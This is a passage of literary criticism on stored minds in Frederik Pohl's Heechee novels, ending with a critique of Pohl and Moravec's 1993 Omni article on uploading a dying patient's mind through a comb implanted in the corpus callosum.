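Essie's case is simpler, because nobody doubts that she is the same person after her heart has stopped and restarted and she has had about a hundred transplants. When a transplanted kidney fails, the doctor says machines could keep her stable indefinitely. Broadhead wants to leave it at that, but Essie chooses a dangerous operation. The doctor tells Broadhead, "She's the patient, Robin, not you," but nobody asks the Dead Men whether they want to go on as they are.

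### Broadhead in storage

In *Heechee Rendezvous* (1984), Broadhead dies and becomes a stored mind himself, and in *The Annals of the Heechee* (1987) he tells his story as one. He has no body to wear out, he can surround himself with any scene he likes, and he thinks thousands of times faster than the living. But conversations with living people feel very long to him. He still feels guilty and worries, and he now also worries about whether he is really Broadhead or only a copy that remembers being him.

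In these later books, the Heechee treat their stored dead far better than anyone treats Henrietta. They call them Ancient Ancestors and ask their advice.

Because Broadhead narrates, it is hard to doubt that he is a person. This makes the earlier book more troubling in retrospect, since Henrietta is a stored mind too. He is just a much better copy, with a wife who looks after him.

### Pohl's own case for storage

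Pohl also argued for storing minds in machines outside his fiction. *Souls in Silicon* (Pohl and Moravec, 1993), an article in the November issue of the magazine *Omni*, describes how it might work. Pohl wrote it with Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, thirteen years after the novel, so it isn't a reliable guide to what Pohl thought in 1980.

They imagine a patient of nearly ninety with six months to live. Surgeons expose the corpus callosum, the bundle of about half a billion fibres that joins the two halves of the brain, and computer experts slide a very fine comb into it. The comb has a hundred thousand teeth with a hundred thousand contacts each, about twenty contacts for every fibre. At first, a computer worn as a helmet only monitors the signals between the halves. It gradually builds a model of the patient's mind, then adds messages of its own, and takes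 over as the brain fails.

This avoids the main problem Albert sees in the Dead Men, because the machine learns from a living brain over a long time. The paper acknowledges that the corpus callosum doesn't directly reach the brainstem or the cerebellum, and that nobody knew how to connect nerve signals to wires because the signals are partly chemical.

By the end, the computer remembers what the patient remembers and likes what the patient likes. Pohl and Moravec write, "It is you," but they assert this disputed claim more than they argue for it. They have just described the computer as a companion that learns about the patient and exists alongside the patient for some time. Such a companion could know everything about the patient and still be someone else.

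They answer the objection that this isn't really living by asking whether Stephen Hawking is alive. Hawking, the physicist, was almost completely paralysed and spoke through a synthesizer, but he was obviously still himself. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a person needs a working body or a natural voice. It doesn't settle the harder question of whether the patient in the article is still himself after losing his brain, because Hawking still had his.

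Pohl and Moravec are otherwise cheerful about stored life. Stored people can have better senses than living people, as well as simulated holidays and even sex, and one of the imaginary worlds available to them is the Heechee universe. They also have jobs, and the patient turns down his old company to explore Pluto for NASA, so he can evidently refuse an employer, which Henrietta never could. Pohl and Moravec write that he has all eternity as long as he keeps paying his utility bills.
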